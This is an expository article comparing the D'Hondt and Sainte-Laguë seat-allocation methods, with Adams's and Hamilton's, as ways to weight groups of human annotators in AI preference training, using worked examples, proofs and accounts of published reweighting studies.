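# D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë as rules for weighting groups of annotators in AI preference training

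## How annotator groups come to have weights, and what seat allocation has to do with it

The D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë methods divide the seats of a parliament among parties in proportion to their votes. A party's exact share is almost never a whole number of seats, so any such method has to round, and these two round with different aims. According to *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017), Sainte-Laguë's method keeps the variance in representatives per voter small, while D'Hondt's only limits the representation of the most represented voter. Both methods were in use before they got their current names. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) dates the first use of D'Hondt's method to 1791 and of Sainte-Laguë's to 1842, both in the United States. The French mathematician Sainte-Laguë did not propose his version until 1910, according to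 *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020).

Companies that train AI models on human judgements face a similar problem. The people who supply the judgements, usually called annotators or raters, differ by country, age, language, religion and opinion, and each group ends up with some share of the influence over how the model behaves. A developer who wants those shares to be proportional needs a way to measure how far a given set of shares is from proportional, and the mathematics of seat allocation offers two.

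### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

In the usual set-up an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. Many thousands of such choices go into a reward model, a model that gives every response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If response $y_1$ has score $r(y_1)$ and response $y_2$ has score $r(y_2)$, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

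$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as the formula allows. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the scores fit the choices worse. Each comparison adds $\ln(1 + e^{r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})})$ to the loss. This term is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher score than the rejected one, and large when the rejected response has the much higher score.

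The second stage trains the policy, meaning the model that will actually answer users, seen as a set of probabilities over responses. Reinforcement learning moves those probabilities towards responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying from the model that training started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

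Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest, even when the score is mistaken. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages and a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model and has the penalty built in.

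### Where a group's weight comes from

Neither stage has a setting for groups, but groups still acquire weight because the loss is a sum, and a group that contributes more terms to it has more influence. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), the loss is a sum over pairs of responses, with each pair's term multiplied by the number of people who prefer one response to the other, so the head count acts as a weight.

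To see how much each group contributes, sort the comparisons by group. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the mean loss on the comparisons from group $g$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The whole loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g s_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad \sum_g s_g = 1,$$

and $s_g$ is the group's allocated share, the fraction of the training weight that it actually receives. If nobody sets any weights, $s_g$ is simply the group's fraction of all comparisons. That fraction depends on how many of the group's members the developer recruited and on how many comparisons each of them supplied.

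The number of comparisons per person can vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's right to a say, such as how many hours people work or how the data is processed. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which people with recorded demographics scored several chatbot responses at a time. They turned every pair of responses with different scores into a comparison. A person who gives four responses four different scores produces six comparisons, and a person who scores all four the same produces none, so decisive people have more influence on an unweighted loss than indifferent ones.

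Sana and colleagues correct for this by dividing each person's total loss by the number of comparisons that person supplied, which they describe as "one person, one voice". A group's allocated share then depends on how many people it has rather than how many comparisons they supplied, and $L_g$ becomes an average over people. They then multiply each person's mean loss by a weight $w_i$, so a group's allocated share is the sum of its members' weights divided by the sum of everyone's. Their weight is the probability that a lottery for a demographically balanced panel would draw that person, but any other weight could be used in the formula. They also divide by the total weight within each batch of training data, so doubling every weight changes nothing. Only shares matter, which makes the comparison with seats fair.

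How much the correction for volume matters depends on the data. The PRISM pool of Sana and colleagues had 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons, about 41 each. A subset of 230 people labelled in PRISM as representative of the United States made up 16.5 per cent of the raters and supplied 16.5 per cent of the comparisons, so the correction hardly changes that subset's total weight. The two shares may differ for other groups, or for contractors whose pay depends on output.

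### Shares, ratios and whole seats

A group's target share, $v$, is the fraction of the total say it is meant to have. Its pool share, $p$, is the fraction of the available annotators or comparisons that comes from it. Its representation ratio, $s/v$, is its allocated share divided by its target share. A group with a ratio above 1 is over-represented, and a group with a ratio of 0.5 has half the say it was meant to have.

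In a hypothetical pool of 200 people, 100 belong to group A, 80 to group B and 20 to group C. Each member of A or C supplies 20 comparisons, and each member of B supplies 40.

| Group | Target share | Pool share (people) | Pool share (comparisons) | Representation ratio with no weights set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.97 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.02 |

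Recruitment left A somewhat short, and volume did the rest. Group B, meant to have 29 per cent of the say, has a majority of it. Now suppose that everyone in A prefers one response to a prompt and everyone in B and C prefers the other. For a single pair of responses with freely adjustable scores, the loss is smallest when the score gap equals $\ln(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the fraction of the weight behind a response. With no weights set, A's favourite trails by 0.59 points. With allocated shares equal to target shares, it leads by 0.58. The reward model's ranking has flipped and nobody has changed an opinion. (A share of the loss is still not the same thing as influence over the finished policy, which can exaggerate or erase a small lead.)

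Multiplying the loss on each comparison from A by 1.79, from B by 0.51 and from C by 0.98 corrects the shares in this example, making every representation ratio exactly 1. Loss weights can take any fractional value, so the D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë criteria agree on these weights as long as nothing else constrains them.

Seats, however, must be whole numbers. Suppose the developer can afford a panel of ten people who will judge everything. Each group's exact due is its target share times the number of seats, which gives 6.4 for A, 2.9 for B and 0.7 for C. The apportionment problem is to find whole numbers that add up to the number of seats and depart from the dues as little as possible. This is difficult because there are several reasonable ways to measure the departure, and they can lead to different panels.

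The two criteria disagree here. Seven seats for A, three for B and none for C gives representation ratios of 1.09, 1.03 and 0. Six, three and one gives 0.94, 1.03 and 1.43. The D'Hondt criterion selects the allocation whose largest ratio is smallest, which is seven, three and none. No group then exceeds its due by more than 9 per cent, but C gets no seats. The Sainte-Laguë criterion selects the allocation with the smallest sum of squared departures from a ratio of 1, counted per person across all the groups. Leaving C without a seat adds a lot to that sum, so this criterion selects six, three and one, even though C then has 43 per cent more than its due.

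No published study seems to have compared the two rules on annotators, or used either to set annotator weights. The theorems are about seats, and the experiments on annotator weights use other rules, so most of what can be said about D'Hondt or Sainte-Laguë in preference training is derived rather than tested. The nearest proposal is in Peters (2024), *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*. Peters imagines that 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If the raters vote separately on every prompt, the majority always wins, and the training data never favour emojis. Peters would instead record how often each rater has been satisfied and prioritise those who have lost out, using a rule that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén devised in the 1890s. The data would then favour emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts. The proposal is related to D'Hondt's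 method, since *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* lists sequential versions of Phragmén's rule among that method's extensions. But it shares out decisions among the raters who are present, and sets no weights to correct for who is missing.

### Whose shares count as the target

Both criteria take the target shares as given, and choosing those shares is a separate moral decision. Neither criterion tests whether the targets are right, so a developer who sets lopsided targets will get lopsided weights with excellent representation ratios.

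One option is to weight groups by their share of a territory's population. Sana and colleagues targeted US adults and took their proportions from census estimates and, for religion, from a Pew Research Center survey. The democratic argument for this option is that each resident counts once, whether or not they use the product. Choosing a population still doesn't determine which traits define the groups. Their quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, but not place of residence, and only 56 of the 145 people on the resulting panel were recorded as being in the United States. They accepted this compromise to keep the pool large enough. Groups need not be demographic. Kim and colleagues, for example, put two people in the same group if they rank the same response first.

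Another option is to base the targets on the model's users, who use its answers every day and whom a company can count. But each group's share of users depends on who can afford the product, who speaks its languages and where the company has chosen to sell it, so the targets depend on these things too and shift with each marketing campaign.

The third possible target population, and the hardest to count, is everyone the model affects. It includes people who never type a prompt, such as job applicants whose letters a model sorts. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, seems to favor this choice. She contrasts AI laboratories, academics and online commentators with everyone else, and argues that decision makers seldom hear what everyone else has to say about living with AI. One could also weight people by how much a model affects them, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

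The choice of target population can affect the weights far more than the choice between D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë. In the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a third of some 1,000 participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's people. If each participant counts equally, the representation ratio of US residents is about 8 when the target is the world's population. It would be 1 if the target were the company's users and a third of them lived in the United States. OpenAI wrote of reflecting the values of "all the people we serve", which sounds more like users than humanity, but it published no target shares.

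### What developers have disclosed

That survey is one of the fuller first-hand accounts of who supplies a developer's feedback. Participants came from 19 countries and had to be able to read English. Each ranked responses to 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but did not describe any weights for countries or other groups.

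A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), does contain a weighting rule. Hitzig and colleagues had the participants rate written criteria for a good response, and scored responses by the criteria they met. Each criterion counts in proportion to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. The weight depends on how many people rated a criterion, but not on which groups they belong to. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores primarily as a diagnostic and research tool, and warn that the condensed version of the criteria often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

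Much less is public about the annotators behind commercial models. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of candidate replies. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes a similar arrangement, in which human reviewers judge several responses to a prompt on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Anthropic gets its human-made data from internal teams and outside vendors and keeps further details proprietary. Neither company appears to have published the make-up of these workforces or any rule for weighting groups of annotators within them.

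This is the norm in the industry, or close to it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions, 34 of them about the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Part of one question covers where data workers are located, and a company can satisfy that part by naming the countries that hold at least a quarter of them. None of the 100 questions directly covers how much each group's judgements count.

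## The D'Hondt criterion: making the largest over-representation as small as possible

If group $i$ gets $a_i$ of a panel's $n$ seats, its allocated share is $s_i = a_i/n$. The D'Hondt criterion minimises the largest representation ratio,

$$\max_i \frac{s_i}{v_i} = \frac{1}{n}\max_i \frac{a_i}{v_i},$$

which can't fall below 1. Target shares and allocated shares both add up to 1, so if one group falls short of its due, another must exceed it. The largest ratio equals 1 only when every group gets exactly its due.

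### Finding the allocation and proving that it is the best

D'Hondt's procedure avoids having to try every allocation. It divides each group's target share by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the $n$ seats to the $n$ highest quotients. *Rethinking the D'Hondt method* (Medzihorsky, 2019) illustrates this with three parties competing for five seats with 60, 28 and 12 per cent of the votes. The same numbers could describe three groups of annotators and a panel of five.

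| Group | ÷1 | ÷2 | ÷3 | ÷4 | ÷5 | Seats | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | **60** | **30** | **20** | **15** | 12 | 4 | 1.33 |
| B (28%) | **28** | 14 | 9.3 | 7 | 5.6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C (12%) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The quotient $v/k$ is the share of people each seat would represent if the group held $k$ seats. A high quotient therefore means a low representation ratio, and each seat goes to the group it would over-represent least. Before the fifth seat is allocated, A has three seats, B has one and C has none. One more seat would raise A's ratio to 1.33, B's to 1.43 or C's to 1.67, so A gets the seat.

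Making the best choice at each step doesn't always lead to the best final result, so the claim needs a proof. Let $a$ be the D'Hondt allocation and $b$ any other allocation of the same $n$ seats. The totals are equal, so some group $j$ must have more seats under $b$ than under $a$, which means at least $a_j + 1$. The quotient $v_j/(a_j+1)$ did not win a seat in D'Hondt's procedure, so it is no higher than any quotient that did. In particular, it is no higher than $v_i/a_i$ for any group $i$ that has a seat. Turning these fractions over gives

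$$\frac{b_j}{v_j} \;\ge\; \frac{a_j+1}{v_j} \;\ge\; \max_i \frac{a_i}{v_i}.$$

Dividing by $n$ turns these terms into representation ratios. Group $j$'s ratio under $b$ is at least as large as the largest ratio under D'Hondt, so no allocation can have a smaller largest ratio than D'Hondt's. Unless the last winning quotient ties with the first losing one, the second inequality is strict and only D'Hondt's allocation reaches the minimum.

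Comparing the losing and winning quotients is also a quick way to check a result. Pukelsheim (2016), in *Proportional Representation*, calls this comparison the Max-Min Inequality, and it holds for every divisor method. A divisor method awards seats one at a time, each to the group with the highest quotient, which is the group's target share divided by a number that grows with the seats it already holds. In the example, the highest losing quotient is 14 and the lowest winning quotient is 15. Dividing the three target shares by any number between 14 and 15 and dropping the fractions again gives four, one and zero seats.

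### How the method came to have this justification

Peters (2025) explains in *COMSOC Lecture 4* that Thomas Jefferson rounded each state's number of representatives down because the US constitution allowed at most one for every 30,000 people. Jefferson fixed the divisor at 30,000 and let it determine the size of the House, whereas the modern version fixes the number of seats and adjusts the divisor. Victor D'Hondt, a Belgian professor of law, wanted a method that was easy to learn and apply. According to Medzihorsky, neither man thought of his method as minimising a measure of disproportion.

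That argument appears in Sainte-Laguë (1910), in *La représentation proportionnelle et la méthode des moindres carrés*. Sainte-Laguë compared what each voter gets with what each voter is due. If $S$ people vote and there are $N$ seats, every voter is entitled to $N/S$ of a seat. A party with $A$ voters and $\alpha$ seats provides $\alpha/A$ of a seat to each of them, so the error per voter is

$$\frac{\alpha}{A} - \frac{N}{S} = \frac{N}{S}\left(\frac{s}{v} - 1\right).$$

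He observed that one can consider only the positive errors, which belong to the best-represented voters, and minimize the largest. He showed that this leads to D'Hondt's rule, and credited part of the reasoning to a pamphlet by Equer, who had proposed his own rule. The party with the largest positive error also has the largest representation ratio, as the right-hand side of the formula shows.

Other rules based on extreme errors are possible, but they can leave the result undecided in ordinary cases. Pólya (1918), in *Sur la représentation proportionnelle en matière électorale*, considered a rule that minimises the largest error per voter in either direction. Suppose that three groups are due 0.24, 2.76 and 3 of six seats. A single seat would give the first group more than four times its due, so the rule gives it none, an error of 100 per cent. Any smaller error in the other two groups makes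 no difference, so giving them three seats each is as good as giving them five and one. Equer's rule, which minimises the gap between the best- and worst-represented voters, can fail in a similar way when there are four or more parties. Pólya found that D'Hondt's is the only rule of this kind that, for any number of seats and parties, leaves the result undecided only in exceptional cases.

### The fraction of votes represented exactly

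Medzihorsky makes the largest ratio, 1.33, easier to picture by converting it into a share of the voters. In the example, each of A's four seats stands for 15 per cent of the votes. If B's one seat also stands for 15 per cent, 15 of B's 28 percentage points are counted, and none of C's 12, because C has no seat. The counted votes, 60 points for A and 15 for B, are in the same proportion as the seats and make up 75 per cent of the total. Medzihorsky calls the remaining 25 per cent, 13 points from B and 12 from C, residual votes.

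For any allocation, we can count only some of the votes so that the counted votes are proportional to the seats. From each group $i$, we count votes equal to a fraction $c\,s_i$ of the total, with the same $c$ for all groups. No group can supply more votes than it has, so $c\,s_i \le v_i$. The largest possible $c$ is therefore the smallest value of $v_i/s_i$ among the groups with seats, which is 1 divided by the largest representation ratio. Since the $s_i$ add up to 1, $c$ is also the total fraction of votes counted. D'Hondt's method minimises the largest ratio, so it maximises this fraction. Moving a seat from A to B would reduce the fraction counted from 75 to 70 per cent.

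*One Man, One Vote, One Price* (Kóczy and Sziklai, 2026) gives the method an economic interpretation that leads to the same numbers. If the target shares are budgets and every seat costs 15 points, A buys four seats and has nothing left, B buys one and has 13 points left, and C can't afford any. All five seats are sold, and no group can pay for another seat. The unspent money is Medzihorsky's residual. D'Hondt's method can therefore claim to be fair between groups, since each faces the same price, but the leftover money buys no influence.

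The split between counted and residual votes is only an accounting method, though, and doesn't identify 13 particular people in every 100 whom B's seat fails to represent. All of B's members share that seat, and each has about 54 per cent as much say as a member of A.

Residuals can be large in practice. Medzihorsky calculated total residuals of 26, 29, 36 and 31 per cent for the four European Parliament elections that Britain held under D'Hondt's method between 1999 and 2014. Constituencies with fewer seats tended to have larger residuals. Small parties that stood across the country bore most of the loss, while the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, who each stood in a single constituency, bore little of it. By the same arithmetic, a developer who filled a separate small panel for each language or topic could expect a larger residual than with one large panel, and small groups spread thinly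 across all the panels would be the most likely to be under-represented.

Medzihorsky also shows how to allow for people missing from the records, which matters for annotators because target shares often come from incomplete surveys. Suppose the shares of 60, 28 and 12 per cent describe only four-fifths of the population, and nobody knows which groups the rest belong to. The fraction that the 4–1–0 panel represents exactly falls to 60 per cent in the worst case, where none of the missing people are in A, and rises to 85 per cent in the best case, where all of them are.

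### Gallagher's objection

D'Hondt's method maximises the fraction of votes represented exactly, which is a sum over all the parties. Medzihorsky replies with this point to the political scientist Michael Gallagher, who argued in 1991 that the method does not optimise any overall quantity. Gallagher's view is understandable, because the largest ratio belongs to one party and the ratios of the others can change without affecting it.

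Lijphart and Gibberd observed that D'Hondt's method also minimises the sum of the quotients that win no seat, but Gallagher dismissed this as a criterion. Peters describes a version that is easier to interpret. If a person gets one unit of satisfaction from their group's first seat, half a unit from the second, a third from the third, and so on, D'Hondt's method maximises total satisfaction. For every 100 people, the 4–1–0 allocation yields $60\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14) + 28 = 153$ units, and 3–2–0 yields 152.

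So Gallagher's claim is false, but refuting it does little to support D'Hondt's method in particular. Every divisor method picks the highest numbers from a table of quotients, so it maximises their sum and, as *Apportionment* points out, their product. It is easier to find an overall quantity that a method maximises than to show that the quantity deserves to be maximised.

Medzihorsky's quantity is the easiest of these to interpret, but it depends only on the reciprocal of the largest ratio, so the two always rank a pair of allocations in the same order. Medzihorsky reports that the residual fraction meets 8.5 of the 12 criteria that Taagepera and Grofman proposed for measures of disproportion, against 3.5 for the largest ratio. The residual fraction is easier to read, partly because it runs from 0 to 1, but that can't be a reason to prefer a different allocation.

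The measure also applies to things that come in any amount, so it is useful for training weights. Medzihorsky replaces seats with assets and votes with expectations, and interprets the residual as the fraction of expectations left unsatisfied. In the hypothetical pool of 200 annotators described earlier, group B had a ratio of 1.97 without weights. One divided by 1.97 is 0.51, so by this measure 49 per cent of the expectations are unsatisfied. Correcting the weights reduces the largest ratio to 1 and the unsatisfied fraction to zero.

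Under this measure, group A's expectations count as satisfied only to the extent that A has as much weight per person as B, the most favoured group. A is due 64 per cent of the weight in that pool and holds 36 per cent, but is credited with only 18 points.

### Whether the greatest privilege is what matters

The criterion rests on the moral premise that an allocation is as bad as its largest over-representation. This is reasonable for some tasks, such as Kóczy and Sziklai's example of a bank deciding where to put cash machines. A busy machine is of little concern to the bank, but an underused one is not worth the cost. Panel seats resemble cash machines if each is expensive and the developer wants every one to represent many people. *The Maximin Support Method* (Sánchez-Fernández, Fernández García and colleagues, 2018) similarly describes D'Hondt's method as making the support of the least-supported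 winner as large as possible. In the 4–1–0 panel, every seat represents at least 15 per cent of the people, while a seat for C would represent only 12 per cent.

The premise also suits a developer whose main fear is capture. The developer can clearly promise that no group has more than 1.33 times its proportional share, and no other allocation of the five seats allows a lower limit.

Keeping the largest ratio low also gives some protection against exclusion. All the votes of a group without a seat are residual, so the groups without seats can't together make up more than the residual fraction. In the previous section's ten-seat panel, the largest ratio was 1.09, so the groups left out could have at most 9 per cent of the target say between them. (The one group left out had 7 per cent.) But this limits only the total, and a single small group may bear the whole loss.

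The main weakness of the criterion is that it measures only how far the most over-represented group exceeds its due share, and a group with no seats can never be that group. Group C, with 12 per cent of the votes and no seats, therefore cannot determine the maximum. C could not have won a seat however the other votes were split. Pukelsheim's formulas imply that, with three groups and five seats, a group needs at least one-seventh of the total to have any chance of a seat under D'Hondt's method, and is certain of one only above one-sixth.

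Sainte-Laguë also objected more generally to rules based only on extremes. He imagined two series of 1,000 measurements. In the first, half the errors are +1 and half are −1. In the second, the only errors are one of +2 and one of −2. Under a rule based only on the largest error, the second series is worse, although 998 of its measurements are exactly right. For seats, this would mean choosing an allocation that treats everyone somewhat unfairly over one that treats almost everyone perfectly.

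The number of over-represented people makes no difference either. Kóczy and Sziklai divide 17 seats among six US states, using populations from the 2020 census. The table gives their results for D'Hondt's method and for Adams's, which makes the largest under-representation as small as possible. The ratios are calculated from the unrounded dues.

| State | Exact due | D'Hondt seats | D'Hondt ratio | Adams seats | Adams ratio |
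|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 7.93 | 9 | 1.13 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Utah | 4.49 | 5 | 1.11 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Montana | 1.49 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.34 |
| South Dakota | 1.22 | 1 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.64 |
| North Dakota | 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Wyoming | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.26 |

D'Hondt's method gives Colorado a seat more than its due and leaves Wyoming, which is due four-fifths of a seat, with none. Moving Colorado's ninth seat to Wyoming would bring each state closer to its due, but the criterion rules this out because Wyoming's ratio would then be 1.26, higher than Colorado's 1.13. It makes no difference that Wyoming has about 578,000 people and Colorado 5.8 million, or that Wyoming otherwise gets no seat at all. If these were groups of annotators, it would be hard to explain to the smallest group that it had no say because any seat would over-represent it.

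### Adams's method

Adams's method, named after the US president John Quincy Adams, makes the *smallest* representation ratio as large as possible. Its divisors are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Dividing by zero is treated as giving an infinite quotient, so every group gets one seat before any group gets a second. For groups of 60, 28 and 12 per cent and five seats, it gives 3–1–1, as does Sainte-Laguë's method. Compared with D'Hondt, the smallest ratio rises from 0 to 0.71, but the largest also rises, from 1.33 to 1.67.

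Kóczy and Sziklai prove that D'Hondt's and Adams's methods are mirror images: D'Hondt's maximises the smallest number of people per seat, and Adams's minimises the largest. According to Peters, D'Hondt's is the only divisor method that never gives a group less than its exact due rounded down. Adams's is the only one that never gives a group more than its due rounded up, so it could not give Colorado nine seats.

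In *The Hamilton Apportionment Method Is Between the Adams Method and the Jefferson Method*, Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck (2006) compared divisor methods with Hamilton's method, which rounds each district's proportional share down and gives the leftover seats to the districts with the largest fractions. They found that Jefferson's method, which is the same as D'Hondt's, is the only divisor method that consistently favours large districts relative to Hamilton's, and that Adams's is the only one that consistently favours small districts.

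Adams's method is attractive for a panel of annotators because it gives every group a seat, provided there are at least as many seats as groups. With fewer seats, some group has a ratio of 0 under every allocation, and, as Pólya noted of the corresponding rule for negative errors, the criterion no longer distinguishes between allocations. Maximising the smallest ratio is also not the same as minimising the loss of the worst-served group, because a ratio measures a group's say in training, not how well the trained model serves it.

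Guaranteeing every group a seat can greatly over-represent small groups, even when there are enough seats to do so. Suppose four groups have target shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, and the panel has five seats. D'Hondt's method gives all five to the largest group, whose ratio is then 1.03. Adams's method gives that group two seats and the others one each, so three groups with 3 per cent of the people between them hold a majority.

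## The Sainte-Laguë criterion: minimising squared disproportion per person

D'Hondt's criterion depends only on the best-represented group. Sainte-Laguë wanted every voter's error to count, so he used Gauss's method of least squares, which physicists used to judge the precision of a series of measurements by adding up the squared errors.

Measured against an equal say, each group member's error is $s/v - 1$, which is +1 for someone with a double say and −1 for someone whose group has no seats. The Sainte-Laguë criterion squares these errors and averages them over everyone in the target population. Group $i$ makes up a fraction $v_i$ of that population, so the average is

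$$\sum_i v_i\left(\frac{s_i}{v_i}-1\right)^2 \;=\; \sum_i \frac{(s_i-v_i)^2}{v_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{v_i} - 1.$$

Hanretty (2026), in *The measurement of disproportionality in mixed member systems*, gives the first two forms and notes that the second resembles chi-squared, a statistic that compares observed counts with expected ones. If the seats are the observed counts and the exact dues are the expected ones, chi-squared is this index times the number of seats. The third form is the quickest to calculate. (With pool shares in place of target shares, the same kind of sum determines the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same precision.)

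Hanretty points out that the ratio of seat share to vote share, averaged over voters, is $\sum_i v_i (s_i/v_i) = \sum_i s_i = 1$ for every allocation, because others lose any extra say that one person gains. No method can therefore optimise this average, although people sometimes describe Sainte-Laguë's method as doing so. Allocations differ in how widely the ratios spread around 1, and the index is the variance of the ratios.

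*Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* connects this to D'Hondt's criterion through an idea of Phragmén's. Each seat is one unit of "load", and the group that holds the seat divides it equally among its members. Minimising the largest load on any voter leads to D'Hondt's method, and minimising the variance of the loads leads to Sainte-Laguë's.

### Why the divisors are odd numbers

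The number of seats is fixed, so minimising the index means minimising $\sum_i a_i^2/v_i$, where $a_i$ is the number of seats that group $i$ holds. If a group with $a$ seats gets another, the sum rises by

$$\frac{(a+1)^2-a^2}{v} = \frac{2a+1}{v}.$$

A group's first seat therefore adds $1/v$ to the sum of squares, its second $3/v$, its third $5/v$ and so on. Sainte-Laguë listed these amounts in a table with one row for each party. Any allocation of $n$ seats corresponds to $n$ entries, taken from the left of each row, and their total is the sum of squares. The $n$ smallest entries in the table have the smallest possible total, and they always correspond to a real allocation because the entries increase along every row. Giving each seat in turn to the group for which it adds least therefore minimises the sum.

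The procedure divides each group's target share by 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on and gives the seats to the $n$ highest quotients, because giving each seat to the group with the highest quotient leaves the least squared disproportion. Like D'Hondt's method, this is equivalent to dividing the target shares by a common number and rounding, but it rounds to the nearest whole number instead of down.

The proof works because each further seat given to a group adds more to the total being minimised than the one before. *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (Kawane, Nagano and Izunaga, 2026) gives a general version for all divisor methods and shows that an allocation is optimal exactly when no transfer of a single seat between two groups would lower the total. Anyone can therefore check a proposed panel by trying every such transfer.

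### Three seats, one and one

For the groups with 60, 28 and 12 per cent and a panel of five, the quotients are as follows.

| Group | ÷1 | ÷3 | ÷5 | ÷7 | Seats | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | **60** | **20** | **12** | 8.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B (28%) | **28** | 9.3 | 5.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C (12%) | **12** | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.67 |

The exact proportional shares are 3, 1.4 and 0.6 seats, so rounding each to the nearest whole number gives the same panel. The next table compares this panel with D'Hondt's 4–1–0 and with 3–2–0 and shows how much each group adds to the index.

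| Panel | From A | From B | From C | Index | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1–1 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 1.67 (C) |
| 3–2–0 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.120 | 0.171 | 1.43 (B) |
| 4–1–0 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 1.33 (A) |

The two criteria rank these three panels in opposite orders. A group without seats always adds its target share to the Sainte-Laguë index, so leaving C out adds 0.12, which is more than the whole index for 3–1–1. Giving C, the smallest group, a seat makes it the most over-represented, with a ratio of 1.67, so 3–1–1 is the worst of the three by D'Hondt's criterion. That over-representation adds only 0.053 to the Sainte-Laguë index, because C is just 12 per cent of the people.

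Gallagher (1991), in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, uses the same example and adds that a modified Sainte-Laguë method, which Denmark, Norway and Sweden used at the time, produces the 3–2–0 panel. Its first divisor is 1.4 instead of 1, which makes a first seat harder to win. He notes that with ten seats all these methods would give 6–3–1.

### Counting errors per group or per seat

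Least squares alone doesn't determine a rule, because the result depends on whose errors go into the sum. Sainte-Laguë worked out three versions.

| Unit that has the error | Sum to minimise | Next seat goes to the group with the highest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $\sum (s-v)^2/v$ | $v/(2a+1)$ | Sainte-Laguë |
| Group | $\sum (s-v)^2$ | $nv-a$ | Hamilton |
| Seat | $\sum (s-v)^2/s$ | $v/\sqrt{a(a+1)}$ | Hill |

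One more seat changes a group's squared error, measured in seats, by $1 - 2(nv - a)$. If every group counts equally, whatever its size, the next seat should therefore go to the group furthest below its proportional share, which produces Hamilton's method, also known as largest remainders. A fellow teacher named Zivy pointed this out to Sainte-Laguë, who found it curious but thought the premise unacceptable because it gives a party of one voter the same weight as a party of 30,000.

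Hamilton's method often agrees with Sainte-Laguë's, as it does on the panel of five, but under Hamilton's method the arrival of a new party can move a seat between existing ones. Gallagher imagines two seats and two parties with 68 and 22 votes. Both methods give the larger party both seats. Then ten people who had not voted form a third party. Under Hamilton's method the new party wins nothing, but a seat moves from the first party to the second, although neither has gained or lost a vote. Sainte-Laguë's method still gives both seats to the first party. A developer using Hamilton's method could see a similar shift between existing groups on a panel after adding a small group that the original targets had overlooked.

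A group can also lose a seat when the panel grows. Kestelman, in *Apportionment and Proportionality*, notes that after the 1880 US census, Hamilton's method would have given Alabama eight seats in a House of 299 and seven in a House of 300.

To get Sainte-Laguë's method, we must count errors per person as well as measure them as ratios instead of differences. The method does not always minimise the plain sum of $|s/v - 1|$ over the groups, although Kestelman states that it does. Suppose one group is due 10 of 16 seats and ten small groups are due 0.6 of a seat each. Sainte-Laguë's method gives the large group eight seats and eight of the small groups one each, which makes the plain sum 7.53. Giving the large group six seats and every small group one would reduce the sum to 7.07.

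The third version measures how much the number of people per seat varies between groups. If a group already has $a$ seats, another one reduces the sum in proportion to $v^2/(a(a+1))$, which gives the divisors in the last row of the table. Doubled, they are 2.83, 4.90, 6.93 and so on, and Sainte-Laguë noticed that these are close to 3, 5 and 7. He considered errors per seat a much less legitimate basis than errors per voter. But according to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), his calculation leads to the method that Edward Huntington proposed in 1921 and that the United States has used for its House of Representatives since 1941. The method is usually named after Joseph Hill, whose idea Huntington corrected.

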